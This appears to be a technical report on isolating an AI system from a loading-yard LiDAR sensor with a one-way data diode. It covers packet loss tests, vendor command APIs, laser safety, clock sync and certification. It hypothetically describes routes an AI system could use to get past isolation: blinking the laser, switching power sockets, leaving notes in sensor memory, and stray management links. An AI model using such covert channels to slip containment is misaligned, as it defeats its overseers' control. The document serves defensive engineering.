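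According to Menoher, most one-way products have historically been software, typically access rules in a commercial firewall. Others ran on SELinux, a version of Linux with strict built-in access controls. These products share the firewall's weakness, and Mraz and Staubly add that it is hard to prove no data bypasses the rules in such a complex system.

The product name is also an unreliable guide to whether a link is one-way. *One-Way Transfer Device with Secure Reverse Channel* (Carroll, Dunn and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "data diode" for a device with a channel in each direction. Chan and Zhou consider it highly uncertain whether a diode keeps its advantages over a firewall once it has a reverse channel. In the yard, a diode with a reverse channel would lose those advantages, just as it would if a second diode were installed pointing up the mast.

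### What stops working without replies

After Scott restored the link light, his packets still did not arrive because address resolution failed. A sending computer usually has the receiver's IP address, but it also needs the hardware address of the receiver's network card. To get it, the sender broadcasts a request using the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), and the computer with that IP address replies. A diode carries the request to the receiver but cannot carry the reply back.

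Scott's remedy was a fixed ARP entry, in which an administrator stores the hardware address on the sender in advance. The sender can also use a broadcast address, which every computer on that link accepts. A LiDAR unit that supports neither option would need a small computer on the mast to forward its data.

UDP, the User Datagram Protocol, suits a diode because it sends packets without setting up a connection or waiting for acknowledgements. But many programs built on UDP add their own replies. For example, when Scott used the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), the standard Windows program sent one packet, resent it a few times when no acknowledgement came, and then stopped.

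He replaced it with a short script that waits ten milliseconds after each packet and sends the next one regardless. He also had to set a fixed port number for the transfer, because the two computers normally negotiate it. The script then worked, but it sends only 512 bytes every ten milliseconds, or at most about 51 kilobytes a second, so a 10-megabyte file takes more than three minutes.

Besides acknowledgements, TCP requires a three-message handshake to open each connection, and the second message has to come from the receiver. In a unidirectional gateway, the sensor-side program that stands in for the receiver, called a proxy, therefore has to complete the handshake too. In the arrangement that Chan and Zhou describe, a second proxy opens a new TCP connection to the program on the AI side and forwards nothing back. NCC Group's *Sophisticated protection against sophisticated attacks* (2023)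 describes proxies for the same purpose in the Fox DataDiode, a commercial product with 1 and 10 Gbit/s versions.

None of this recovers a lost packet. On an ordinary network the receiver would request it again, but a one-way link carries no requests back, so the sender has to include spare data in advance. The crudest method is repetition. Stevens notes that sending everything twice halves the useful bandwidth.

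Forward error correction also protects against lost packets, but it adds less data than sending everything twice. Suppose the sender has two packets, A and B, and also sends a third that records, bit by bit, where A and B differ. If A is lost, the receiver can rebuild it from B and the third packet. This adds 50% to the traffic instead of 100%, and it works if any one of the three packets is lost. Practical codes apply the idea to much larger groups of packets.

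Stevens's prototype also numbered each file and kept a log, so the receiving side could list what was missing. Somebody could then pass the list to the sending side to have the files resent. He specified that the list must not be passed electronically, because it could be a covert channel, much like an acknowledgement. In the yard, a person would have to read out the missing file numbers, which would come from the AI side's computer.

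### What Story and den Besten measured

The most detailed figures on failures come from *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026). Story and den Besten joined two gigabit media converters with a fibre splitter, looped one output back to the sender and covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025. They tested the link between two Intel mini PCs running Ubuntu Linux and then two Mac minis running macOS.

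Story and den Besten ran 10,000 trials for each combination of settings. Each trial sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums of the data sent and received. They first used a minimal program of their own, with a core of 44 lines of code. It does not repair losses, so a single missing packet meant a failed transfer.

The hardware rarely caused packet loss. Incoming packets wait in a memory buffer until the receiving program reads them, and when the buffer is full, the operating system discards new arrivals. On Linux, this overflow accounted for 99.99% of the lost packets. Of 400,000 trials, 18,484 failed, and all but eight failures coincided with recorded overflows. About one packet in 50 million was lost without explanation.

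The default buffer on Linux holds 213 kilobytes, which a gigabit link fills in about 1.7 milliseconds. A program that stops reading for longer than that, for example to write to disk, loses data. One remedy is to let one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) read packets while another writes them out. At 500 Mbit/s, with large packets, all 10,000 transfers succeeded this way, compared with 32.62% when a single thread did both jobs.

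A larger buffer helped just as much. With ordinary 1,472-byte packets and no speed limit, 9.85% of transfers succeeded with the default Linux buffer and 99.99% with an 8.4-megabyte buffer. An ordinary program can request the larger size on macOS, but on Linux this requires administrator rights. That restriction matters for phones and shared computers, but a yard operator controls the office machine and can change the setting.

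Sending more slowly did not always help. The single-threaded program performed worst at 500 Mbit/s and best, at 99.61%, with no rate limit. Larger packets improved reliability on Linux but sometimes reduced it on macOS. An installer therefore has to test settings on the actual computers, because a setting that seems cautious may perform worse.

Story and den Besten also tested three existing free programs on Linux, without using administrator rights to enlarge the buffer: netcat, a general networking tool; UDPcast, which has built-in error correction; and lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. They then wrote their own, pydiode, which sends each group of 100 packets twice and checks the result against a checksum from the sender. The table shows the fastest settings at which every transfer succeeded:

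| Program on Linux | Settings with no failures in 10,000 transfers | Average time for 1 Gbit |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | None found; 93.89% succeeded | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, capped at 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s |
| Minimal program | Separate writing thread, large packets, capped at 500 Mbit/s | 2.45 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice, no cap | 2.35 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data, no cap | 1.61 s |

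UDPcast and lidi both sometimes failed in their default configurations. With its default of 2% repair data, lidi completed 99.29% of transfers. The others failed because packets tend to be lost in clusters, and a cluster can remove more of one block than the repair data can rebuild.

A test with no failures in 10,000 transfers is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 3,300. At 750 Mbit/s, for example, the minimal program had no failures in one experiment but failed in 0.01% of transfers in another with the same settings.

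For a sensor that runs all year, some incidental faults look more serious than these small percentages. When a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program never exited. UDPcast once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the sender's opening packet. The Mac minis crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours of repeated long transfers. Story and den Besten expect such crashes would be an obstacle in industrial use.

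### Two extra cables and a price gap

An ordinary Ethernet cable also connected the two test computers directly, so that the sender could start and stop programs on the receiver, and both machines were on the campus network for remote management. These connections did not affect the measurements, because Story and den Besten made sure that the test data went through the diode.

The same wiring would provide no security, though, because malicious software on the receiving computer could try to reach the sender over either of the other connections, even while the diode worked perfectly. A real site could easily have the same problem, since the people who install a diode also need a convenient way to manage the computers at each end. mitcdh's *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode* similarly warns that weak security practice on the protected side can undo the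 diode's benefit.

Commercial diodes cost far more than these parts. Scott's parts came to $155, and he put industrial unidirectional gateways at more than $100,000. Story and den Besten also report that some products exceed that price. Both estimates draw partly on sources from 2012, so they may be out of date, and they describe the expensive end of the market.

Some of the price difference pays for equipment that can survive outdoors and for software that handles industrial protocols. Scott says his build could not be trusted with critical work on a factory floor. According to Story and den Besten, makers of the expensive products do not publish reliability figures, so it is unknown whether those products also lose less data. The $70 version blocks the return path by the same physical means, so it is a cheap way to test whether a sensor works over a diode.

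### A LiDAR stream through a diode

As a hypothetical example, suppose the yard's LiDAR unit produces 1.3 million points a second at 12 bytes each. That is 15.6 megabytes a second, or about 125 Mbit/s. With 1,250 bytes of data per packet, the unit would send 12,480 packets a second, each holding about 104 points.

The stream would be too fast for Scott's converters, which run at 10 or 100 Mbit/s, but the gigabit converters in the $70 design could carry it easily.

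If the link loses 0.01% of its packets, about 1.25 packets, containing 130 points, disappear every second. Losses spread evenly would not noticeably change a vehicle count. But in the tests, losses came in clusters that sometimes reached 80 packets or more, so the same average might mean one burst of 80 packets about once a minute. A burst that size contains 6.4 milliseconds of data. If the sensor turns ten times a second, the burst would leave an empty wedge of about 23 degrees in the point cloud for one turn, wide enough to hide a lorry.

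The next turn fills the gap a tenth of a second later. The count remains usable as long as the AI system compares several turns before deciding that a lorry has left. Each packet also has to be readable on its own, so that losing one does not spoil those that follow.

Later data does not replace a lost part of a file. A one-gigabit file split into 1,250-byte packets takes 100,000 packets. If each packet had an independent 0.01% chance of loss, all of them would arrive in only about one attempt in 22,000. If the same average loss came in bursts of 80 packets, about 88% of attempts would succeed, but a failed file would have a much larger gap to repair. In either case, a compressed archive with missing data may be useless, so file transfers need repair data and a checksum.

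Sending the point cloud twice would raise the traffic to 250 Mbit/s. If losses were independent, both copies of a packet would be lost only about once every two hours. But a copy sent immediately after the original may be lost in the same burst. To avoid this, pydiode sends a whole group of 100 packets before repeating it, which at this rate puts about four milliseconds between the copies.

Repetition also doubles the number of packets that the office computer has to read, and slow reading caused nearly all of the losses. For a live feed, it seems better to fix the receiver first. At 125 Mbit/s, the default Linux buffer holds at most about 14 milliseconds of data. An AI program that stops reading for 50 milliseconds to analyse each turn would lose more than half of the data that arrived during that time. A separate program that only collects packets, with a larger buffer, would probably prevent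 most of these losses without adding traffic.

The office can detect missing packets if the sender numbers them, but it cannot find out why they are missing. If the feed stops completely, a cut fibre looks the same as a crashed sender or a LiDAR unit without power. Nobody in the office can send a test message to tell them apart, so someone has to go and look at the mast.

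## What device documentation shows about command paths in LiDAR and other sensors

How much protection a diode on the mast provides depends on what the LiDAR unit would do if a command reached it. Manufacturers document much of this because customers have to configure their units. Documentation from Ouster and Hesai shows that a computer on the same network as the unit can stop the motor, turn off the laser, redirect the point cloud and replace the firmware.

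### What two LiDAR makers let the network change

Ouster's LiDAR sensors contain a web server. Ouster's *API Reference Overview* lists the requests it accepts, from reading the serial number to uploading new firmware, and any program that can send ordinary web requests can make them. The examples use unencrypted HTTP and contain no password, which suggests that a newly installed sensor will accept commands from any computer that can reach it, though a site may be able to add protection.

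Hesai's OT128, a spinning LiDAR with 128 channels, accepts commands over TCP in the company's own format. Hesai's *Use TCP API* shows how to change the operating mode with Hesai's software, a short Python script or a free packet-sending tool. The command needs little more than a code number and one byte of data.

The table compares the main settings in Ouster's *Set configuration parameters* and the API overview with those in Hesai's *OT128 User Manual* (2026). The last column is partly inference because manufacturers describe what a setting is for but rarely how someone could misuse it.

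| Setting | Ouster | Hesai OT128 | Possible physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Normal or standby | In operation or standby | The motor and laser stop or start |
| Motor | Rotation rate, set together with horizontal resolution | 600 or 1,200 turns a minute, in either direction | The motor speeds up, slows down or reverses |
| Scan window | One range of angles | Up to five ranges of angles | Part of the yard disappears from the point cloud, and lasers may go dark there |
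| Laser | Signal multiplier of 1, 2 or 3 | Resolution and firing trigger; no power setting listed | The pattern of emitted light changes |
| Data destination | Any address or host name | One computer, a group or every computer on the link | A machine that relies on the data loses it |
| Clock | Internal, pulse input or network | Network | The motor shifts to match the clock |
| Electrical outputs | Timing pulses, and the restart rule for a safety output | No setting listed | An attached circuit switches |
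| Network link | Address and speed | Address, virtual network and Ethernet role | The unit drops off the network |
| Firmware | Upload and install | Upgrade | Potentially anything the hardware can do |

Restarting an Ouster unit may not undo a hostile change, because the unit saves new settings to permanent memory by default. Ouster's *Standby Operating Mode* includes an example of a single request that stops the motor and laser and keeps them stopped after the next power cycle.

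Ouster's safety output looks like the most dangerous entry. This electrical output, called an output signal switching device (OSSD), stays on while a guarded area is clear and turns off when something enters, which stops the machine. By default, it then stays off until somebody resets it by hand, but a network request can make it turn back on automatically after the area has been clear for as little as one second. If a crane relied on that output alone, it could start moving again before anyone had checked that the area was safe. A well-designed crane would require a separate restart signal, and a safety-rated installation may lock this setting, but neither protection comes from the network.

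A command that changes the Ethernet role of Hesai's OT128 could cut the unit off from its operator. On its type of Ethernet, one end of the cable must act as master and the other as slave, so the connection fails if both ends have the same role. Someone then has to go to the mast with equipment set to the opposite role to restore communication.

Some writable memory has no direct physical effect but could still carry a message. Ouster provides 128 kilobytes of memory on the sensor for notes such as site labels, and the notes survive a restart. An AI system with access could leave text there that a technician's laptop or malicious firmware reads weeks later.

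### The laser beam as a physical effect

A working LiDAR unit always emits laser light into its surroundings, and whoever controls its operating mode can turn that light on and off. Without a data diode, the AI system could signal slowly by switching the unit between normal and standby, and anyone nearby with an infrared-sensitive camera could read the signal.

Both makers rate their units as Class 1, the lowest hazard class in the international laser safety standard, IEC 60825-1, but both still warn against some ways of looking at the beam. Hesai warns against viewing the laser through a magnifying glass or microscope, and tells users to treat the entire cover lens as the place where the beam comes out. In its OS1 manual, Ouster strongly recommends against looking into the window at close range while the unit is running.

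Rotation can help keep the eye's exposure to a LiDAR's laser low. If a narrow beam sweeps past an eye ten centimetres away, the circle it traces at that distance is about 628 millimetres around. A wide-open pupil is about seven millimetres across, so the eye receives roughly one-ninetieth of the light. If the motor stopped with the laser still firing at the eye, the exposure would rise about ninetyfold.

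*Robust Eye Safety for Lidars* (Maass, Meijburg and Robinson, 2022), a patent application from the self-driving car company Motional, describes a safeguard against firing the laser when the lidar is spinning too slowly. The motor and main processor sit in a fixed base, while the spinning part holds the laser and its own rotation sensor. When the base sends a command to fire, a circuit in the spinning part first checks that the speed is high enough, for example at least 600 turns a minute. It keeps checking while the laser is on and cuts the laser off if the speed falls too low.

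The safeguard is meant to work even if an intruder controls the base. In one version, the minimum speed is fixed in the circuit's logic, so no command can lower it. This is similar to a diode, because the circuit makes the action impossible instead of relying on a rule against it. But a patent application does not show that any product works this way.

The laser standard requires a product whose safety class depends on a moving beam to stay within that class if the scan fails. This rule addresses breakdowns, but an attacker who could replace the firmware might stop the motor and disable a software safeguard together, which is less likely to happen by accident. Ouster describes several layers of internal safety interlocks in the OS1 but doesn't specify in that description which of them would still work if the firmware were malicious.

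Cameras can be more vulnerable than eyes. Maass and colleagues warn that a stopped beam may harm digital cameras, though they describe no actual case. In January 2019, engineer Jit Ray Chowdhury reported that photographing an AEye LiDAR unit at the CES trade show in Las Vegas had left permanent spots and lines in his camera's pictures. The unit used 1,550-nanometre light. The front of the eye absorbs most light at that wavelength before it reaches the retina, so manufacturers can use more power than at shorter wavelengths. The case gives installers a reason to check where the cameras point, but it does not show that the OT128, which uses 905 nanometres, or the OS1, which uses 865, would damage a security camera in the yard.

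A diode prevents the AI system from changing the laser's emission over the cable, but the laser keeps firing. The diode also prevents the office from turning the laser off in an emergency. The OT128 has no power switch and starts as soon as it has power, so the yard needs a switch on the mast's electricity supply that people can reach without climbing.

### Keeping time without a return path

Point clouds carry timestamps, and the clock inside a sensor drifts. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) corrects it over the network by sending messages in both directions. A reference clock sends a message at time t1, and the sensor receives it at t2 by its own clock. The sensor sends a message back at t3, and the reference clock receives it at t4. If the journey takes equally long each way, the sensor's clock is ahead by

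error = ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2

Suppose the sensor's clock is five microseconds fast and each message takes two microseconds to arrive. A message sent to the sensor at 0 arrives when the sensor's clock reads 7. The sensor replies when its clock reads 20, which is really 15, and the reply arrives at 17. The formula gives ((7 − 0) − (17 − 20)) / 2 = 5, the sensor's clock error in microseconds. Without the reply, the sensor would have only the seven-microsecond difference, which combines clock error and travel time.

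In the default PTP profile that Ouster describes, the sensor sends one of these return messages every second. If the reference clock is in the office, a diode that passes data only down the mast lets these messages through but blocks everything the clock sends, so synchronisation stops.

Blocking those messages is worthwhile because they can affect the motor. Both makers offer a setting that makes the unit face a chosen angle at the start of every second, so that several units can turn in step. With this setting on, anyone who controls the clock can probably speed up or slow down the motor slightly without sending anything that looks like a command.

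An Ouster LiDAR sensor can take its time from a separate electrical input. According to Ouster's *Time Synchronization*, this input is opto-isolated and accepts one pulse a second from a source such as a GPS receiver. The pulse marks the start of each second, and a short text message from the receiver gives the date and time.

A GPS receiver solves the timing problem but adds another input. Someone with a radio transmitter could send false GPS signals and shift the clock, and the firmware has to interpret text of up to 85 characters from the receiver. The installer also needs to know which other inputs accept that text. An older LiDAR unit described in the *VLP-32C User Manual* can take the same kind of message over Ethernet, so adding a GPS receiver would not by itself stop the network from affecting its clock.

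The OT128 has no equivalent input and accepts only PTP, so the reference clock has to go on the mast, on the sensor side of the diode, where it can exchange messages with the unit in both directions.

A yard with only one unit probably needs neither arrangement, because the office computer can record when each packet arrives, which is accurate enough for counting lorries. If the OT128 loses its reference clock, its own clock typically drifts by no more than one microsecond a second at a steady temperature, or about 86 milliseconds a day. If it has never had a reference clock, it starts counting from an arbitrary date such as 1 January 2000. An Ouster datasheet hosted by the robot maker Clearpath Robotics lists an internal clock drift of ten parts per million, which could add up to 0.86 seconds a day.

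Clock drift matters more if the yard combines data from two sensors. If their clocks differed by 0.86 seconds, a lorry moving at five metres a second would travel 4.3 metres in that time, and the combined point cloud could show it as two lorries.

### Converting the loading-yard unit

If the yard has an Ouster unit, the conversion has to follow a particular order, because several steps need the two-way connection that the diode will remove.

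1. **Configure the unit from the mast.** A technician plugs in a laptop that never connects to the AI side, installs current firmware and sets the rotation rate and scan window. The technician saves these settings permanently, so that the unit returns to them after a power cut.

2. **Copy the calibration data.** The office computer needs the exact angle of each laser beam to turn distances into points, and it cannot ask for them later. Ouster's units supply the angles as downloadable data, and Hesai provides a correction file for each unit. The technician takes the data to the office on a new disk and does not bring the disk back.

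3. **Fix the data destination.** This should be a numerical address, because the unit would have to look up a host name over the network. The technician should also avoid Ouster's "auto" option, which uses the address of whichever computer sends the request. Ouster's settings allow for multicast, where packets go to a group address. That avoids the failed address resolution described earlier, because the sender can calculate the hardware address without asking for it.

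4. **Set up the clock and check it.** With a GPS receiver attached, the technician selects the pulse input and matches its electrical settings to the receiver's. Ouster's *GPS/GNSS Synchronization* gives a network query that confirms whether the unit has locked on to the pulse and can read the text. Nobody in the office will be able to run this query once the diode is in place.

5. **Insert the diode.** The unit's copper cable now ends at a media converter in a locked box on the mast, and the one-way fibre starts there. The short cable between the unit and the converter still carries data both ways, so nothing else should share it except equipment that the operator trusts as much as the sensor.

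6. **Close the other connections.** The technician removes the wireless adapter and blocks the spare maintenance socket. The mast also needs a power supply that the AI side cannot switch. Otherwise the AI system could turn the laser on and off through a network-controlled power socket, even with a perfect diode on the data cable.

7. **Restart everything.** The technician cuts power to the mast, restores it and checks that the point cloud returns to the office with the right settings. Any step that secretly depended on a reply should fail now, while someone is still there to fix it.

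For an OT128, the data destination is easier, because the unit broadcasts to every computer on the link unless somebody changes the setting. The connection is harder because the unit uses a type of Ethernet found mainly in cars. The technician needs Hesai's connection box, or another converter, between the sensor and the media converter. Hesai's box works only while the OT128 is in its default slave role.

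### What the yard gives up

The most obvious loss is remote maintenance. Ouster's *Quick Start Guide* describes a web page where an operator can update firmware, see alerts, download diagnostic files and restore factory settings. After the conversion, the operator can't do any of this remotely. Moving the AI system to a computer with a different address could also require a visit to the mast, unless the sensor broadcasts its data or the new computer uses the old address.

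Hesai's OT128 can still send fault information across the diode without a request, because every point-cloud packet includes the sensor's operating state, a fault code, the health of each laser channel and the motor speed. Each packet also has a sequence number, so the office can count missing packets. An Ouster unit provides its full alert log and diagnostic archive only on request, so a small trusted computer on the mast would have to fetch them regularly and send copies down to the office.

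A diode prevents the AI system from adapting the scan to what it sees. With a two-way link, an AI system that couldn't tell whether it was seeing one lorry or two could request a different rotation rate or a narrower window. Such requests could be useful, since Ouster reports that halving the number of measurements extends the range by 15% to 20%. With a diode, the settings have to be chosen in advance. A timer on the mast could switch to another configuration at night, but the vehicle count must not affect the timer.

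A site with one mast can rely on a technician to send any commands the sensor still needs. The OT128 logs how many commands of each type it has carried out since it started, and the technician can compare those counts with their own work. If a count is higher than that work explains, another route to the unit may be open. Malicious firmware could falsify the log, so a normal count is weaker evidence than an abnormal one.

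A separate management network from a control room to the sensor side may be the only practical choice for a company with two hundred masts, though it seems hard to justify for one yard. It restores remote updates and diagnosis but adds a new command path. That path stays closed to the AI system only as long as no computer, switch or maintenance laptop is connected to both networks.

### Other types of sensor connection

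The yard's conversion relied on a converter that could separate the two directions. How easy it is to separate them depends on the wiring and varies across four common connections.

**Automotive Ethernet** is the hardest to make one-way at the cable. The OT128 uses a version called 1000BASE-T1, which runs over a single pair of wires. Both ends transmit on that pair at the same time, and each subtracts its own signal from what it measures to recover the other's. Cutting either wire therefore stops communication in both directions. The two ends also have to exchange signals before the link starts, and the slave takes its timing from the master, so a one-way section has to begin after a device that has completed this exchange with the sensor.

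**Camera links** can carry commands to the sensor even though nearly all their data is video. CSI-2, a standard connection between an image sensor and a processor, sends images in one direction over fast data lines. The processor sets exposure, frame rate and other options through a slower two-way control channel. On a short circuit-board connection, the control channel has its own pair of wires, which an engineer could disconnect. But many image sensors lose their settings when powered off, so a small controller on the camera side would have to reload them at every start.

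Longer camera connections in vehicles can carry both video and commands over one coaxial cable. GMSL2, a widely used design, can carry up to six gigabits a second away from the camera and 187.5 megabits a second towards it. Though slower, the return channel could deliver a one-megabyte file to the camera in well under a second.

**HART** adds digital messages to an older analogue connection. Many industrial sensors report a measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a tank gauge might send 4 for empty and 20 for full. HART adds two tones to that current, at 1,200 and 2,200 hertz, to carry ones and zeros at 1,200 bits a second. The tones don't change the analogue reading because they average to zero.

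An engineer cannot assume that an old-fashioned current loop is one-way, because HART messages sent over it can change a sensor's measuring range or make it output a fixed current regardless of what is in the tank. Some sensors have a physical switch that blocks such changes. An isolator that copies the current to a separate circuit can remove the command path entirely, but many isolators are designed to pass HART tones in both directions, so the buyer has to choose one that does not.

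ARINC 429, a data connection used in aircraft since the late 1970s, comes closest to being one-way by design. Each pair of wires has one transmitter and up to 20 receivers, and a receiver that needs to reply must transmit on another pair. An inspector can therefore look for a second pair of wires instead of examining every message. The inspector should still check the receiving equipment, because if it has both transmit and receive ports, adding one cable would let it reply.

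ARINC 429 carries at most 100 kilobits per second, which is enough for altitude and airspeed readings. The LiDAR stream from the earlier example, at 125 megabits per second, would need 1,250 times that capacity.

### What the manuals cannot settle

A sensor's manual lists the commands that the manufacturer wants customers to use, but the unit may accept others. Hesai's user manual refers readers to separate documents, available from technical support, for the full command set, the cybersecurity functions and the meaning of the fault codes. Those documents may describe good access controls, but a buyer can't judge that without seeing them.

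Restricting access to the documents does little to keep the commands secret. The public documentation for ROS, a widely used set of robot software, includes a page on *nebula_hesai_hw_interfaces* that lists Hesai commands by name, including those for spin rate, rotation direction, standby and data destination. Another command changes the control port, which isn't in the OT128 manual's list of settings, but that command may be meant for other Hesai models that the software supports.

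According to the OT128 manual, a user adds a confidence figure to each measured point by sending a general command with a four-byte code for that function. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion codes. Nearly all of them are presumably unused, but a customer cannot learn from the manual which ones do something.

Published documentation can be wrong as well as incomplete. Ouster's *Azimuth Window* guidance first states that the lasers keep firing outside the chosen scan window, and later that the sensor turns them off there. Perhaps the two statements apply to different models or firmware versions. The only reliable way to find out where a unit emits light is to measure it with an infrared camera.

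A diode makes most of these doubts irrelevant for the cable it is on, but not for any other way into the unit. The OT128's connector has two pins marked "reserved", and its connection box has a reserved port that Hesai tells users not to connect to anything. The manual does not identify the pins or the port, which may do nothing or may be test connections that engineers use in the factory.

Radios inside the unit are harder to rule out. Maass and colleagues describe a design in which the fixed base and the spinning laser communicate wirelessly, by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or light, because an ordinary cable would twist. A buyer scanning for radio signals could easily miss a receiver that transmits nothing until it receives the right message.

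Opening the case would answer some of these questions, but Hesai and Ouster both discourage it. Hesai forbids disassembly without written permission and treats it as a breach of warranty. Ouster seals the OS1 and warns that opening it may expose people to hazardous laser radiation. A buyer who wants to know about debug ports could ask the manufacturer for a written list and a circuit diagram, or buy a second unit and pay a laboratory to take it apart. The laboratory's findings would apply only to that hardware version, because a later production run could use a different board under the same model name.

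## Certification, official rules and use in the field

Opening a data diode is usually more informative than opening a LiDAR unit, because a simple diode has few parts and the only claim to check is that data can flow just one way. A laboratory can trace every connection between the diode's two halves and check whether any could carry a signal backwards. Certification bodies approve some diodes on this basis, and power plants, inspectors and armed forces have reasons to want them. Their experience shows that one-way links are practical to run, but there are few measurements of how often the links fail.

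### Checking that a link is one-way

An inspector starts with the circuit diagram and traces every wire and fibre that joins the AI side to the sensor side, including power and ground wires, which are easy to overlook because they aren't meant to carry data. The inspector then compares the diagram with the board, looking for extra parts and for chips with unexplained connections.

Next, an engineer tries to send signals in reverse by shining light and feeding signals into the AI end while watching the sensor end. An optical power meter or an oscilloscope suits this test better than a computer waiting for packets. A network card discards malformed packets before any program sees them, so the computer may miss a usable signal. Even a good reverse test covers only how one working unit behaves on the day of the test.

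In fault analysis, the engineer works out whether each part could create a return path if it broke, short-circuited or overheated. The light source needs particular care because an LED produces a small current when light shines on it, so it can act as a poor detector. The engineer has to show that this current cannot reach the sensor side in a usable form.

A tamper seal lets an inspector see that someone has opened the case since the last check, but it does not keep anyone out. It is useless unless someone records its number and checks it later. Changes to the equipment need similar care, because a new fibre converter or power supply can invalidate an earlier inspection. In the loading yard, checking the equipment against a photograph of the wiring and a list of serial numbers after every visit would probably catch most mistakes.

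### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a *security target*, a document that sets out what the product should do and under what conditions. An independent laboratory checks the product against it, and a certification body issues the certificate.

The certificate includes an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7, which measures how thoroughly the product was checked, not how much it protects. A device that makes one narrow claim can reach the highest level if the manufacturer can prove that claim.

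*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) covers a data diode from the Dutch company Fox Crypto. It defines only one threat, which is that a person or program on the receiving side sends data through the device to the sending side. Its policy lets information flow from sender to receiver and forbids any flow back.

The laboratory evaluated a single aluminium-cased unit with no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory. A detector turns light from the sending network into an electrical signal, and a light source turns that signal back into light for the receiving network. The port on the receiving side has no detector. The port on the sending side works in both directions, so the unit can supply the light the sender's equipment needs to maintain its link.

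Level 7 requires a formal model of the security policy, a complete mapping from the design to the hardware, independent testing and an advanced search for vulnerabilities. TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified the diode at this level, with Riscure as the evaluating laboratory.

The claim holds only if the site meets three conditions, and the loading yard could break any of them:

| Subject | What the site must ensure | How the yard could break it |
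|---|---|---|
| Network | Only these diodes, all pointing the same way, connect the two networks | The barrier's controller is connected to both the office and the mast |
| Physical security | Storage and operation meet the stricter side's requirements | Office staff keep the diode in an unlocked cupboard |
| Power | Nobody on the receiving side can control the diode's power through the network | The diode is plugged into a network-controlled socket in the office |

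The power condition is the least obvious. While the diode has power, its sending-side port shines a steady light towards the mast. If the AI system could switch the diode's socket off and on, it could make that light blink, and malicious firmware on the mast might read the blinks as a message. This could happen even if every part of the diode worked correctly.

The evaluated unit does not include the gateway software at either end or the computers that run it. None of its security objectives covers data delivery, so the diode could lose half of the point cloud and still meet its security claim. The claim holds only if the buyer follows the installation manual.

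A certificate also covers a particular version. Fox's security targets under the same title include Gedrojc (2010) and van Dorsselaer (2018). The company records changes to the document in a classified file, so an ordinary buyer cannot see them. Certificates can expire. The website sec-certs, which tracks them, lists the certificate for ST Engineering's Data Diode Model 328X as valid from June 2020 to June 2025. An old vulnerability analysis cannot cover attacks that researchers discovered later, although expiry itself does not make a diode two-way.

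Certification at the highest level is only partly recognised abroad. The international recognition arrangement named on Fox's certificate covers components only up to level 2, and the European one only up to level 4. A foreign government therefore has to decide for itself how far to trust the most demanding parts of the Dutch evaluation.

In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues repeat a broader complaint that Common Criteria evaluations test the paperwork and not the product. The complaint seems less serious for diodes than for most products, because an evaluator can compare the paperwork with a few parts. That may be why diodes do so well at level 7. Arbit described its own diode as one of only two IT products in the world certified at that level with additions. The complaint is more serious for gateway software, where a tidy specification can cover a great deal of code.

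### Nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have one of the strongest reasons to favour one-way links. A reactor's safety systems shut it down when a reading leaves the permitted range. Other computers at the plant need those readings, but nothing on them should be able to prevent a shutdown.

A 2009 federal rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires nuclear plant operators to protect their computer systems against cyberattack. *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the required standard is "high assurance". Its model layout divides the plant's computers into levels. Safety and security systems occupy the innermost level, and data may flow only outwards from there.

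Operators do not have to copy that layout. The NRC issues such guides to describe methods its staff will accept, and each site has its own approved plan. In a draft revision of the guide, the NRC equates "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", so the standard is more modest than the term "high assurance" suggests.

Of the 55 US nuclear plants operating in January 2026, 54 based their cybersecurity plans on a template from the industry's policy body and one used the commission's guide, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Both documents list 147 controls. The audit describes the plants' critical digital systems as isolated from outside networks, including the internet.

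Inspectors have completed two rounds of visits since 2022 and found hundreds of deficiencies. The total covers whole cybersecurity programmes, so it does not measure how often one-way links fail. The deficiencies do show that execution can differ from an approved plan, even in an industry with unusually strict oversight.

From 2026, a team also visits each plant every three years instead of every two, and spends about a week there. If a technician connected a laptop for one hour every 30 days, only about one five-day visit in six would include that hour, and the inspectors would still have to be at the right cabinet to see it. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on the plant's own records of changes. The auditors judged the inspection programme robust overall, but found that unclear guidance led inspectors and operators to interpret the controls differently.

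The regulations may soon be less specific about method. In June 2026, the commission proposed new security rules. American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* describes them as a move from prescriptive requirements to performance-based ones. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) includes a second revision of the cybersecurity guide to accompany the new rules. For advanced reactors, slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describe a separate rule that ties protection to the consequences of an attack and prescribes no particular method.

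Under such rules, an operator would have to argue that a diode is worth its cost at each boundary. This may be easier for new plants than for old ones. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) sorts a reactor's systems into security zones by the importance of their functions. Sandia suggests that designers can start this work early, before anyone has bought equipment designed to receive replies.

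### Industrial networks and classified networks

NIST's guidance for industrial operators treats one-way hardware as optional. Its guide to operational technology lists a one-way gateway as one means of protecting the lower levels of a plant. Its general catalogue of security controls includes hardware-enforced one-way flow as an enhancement that an organisation may select.

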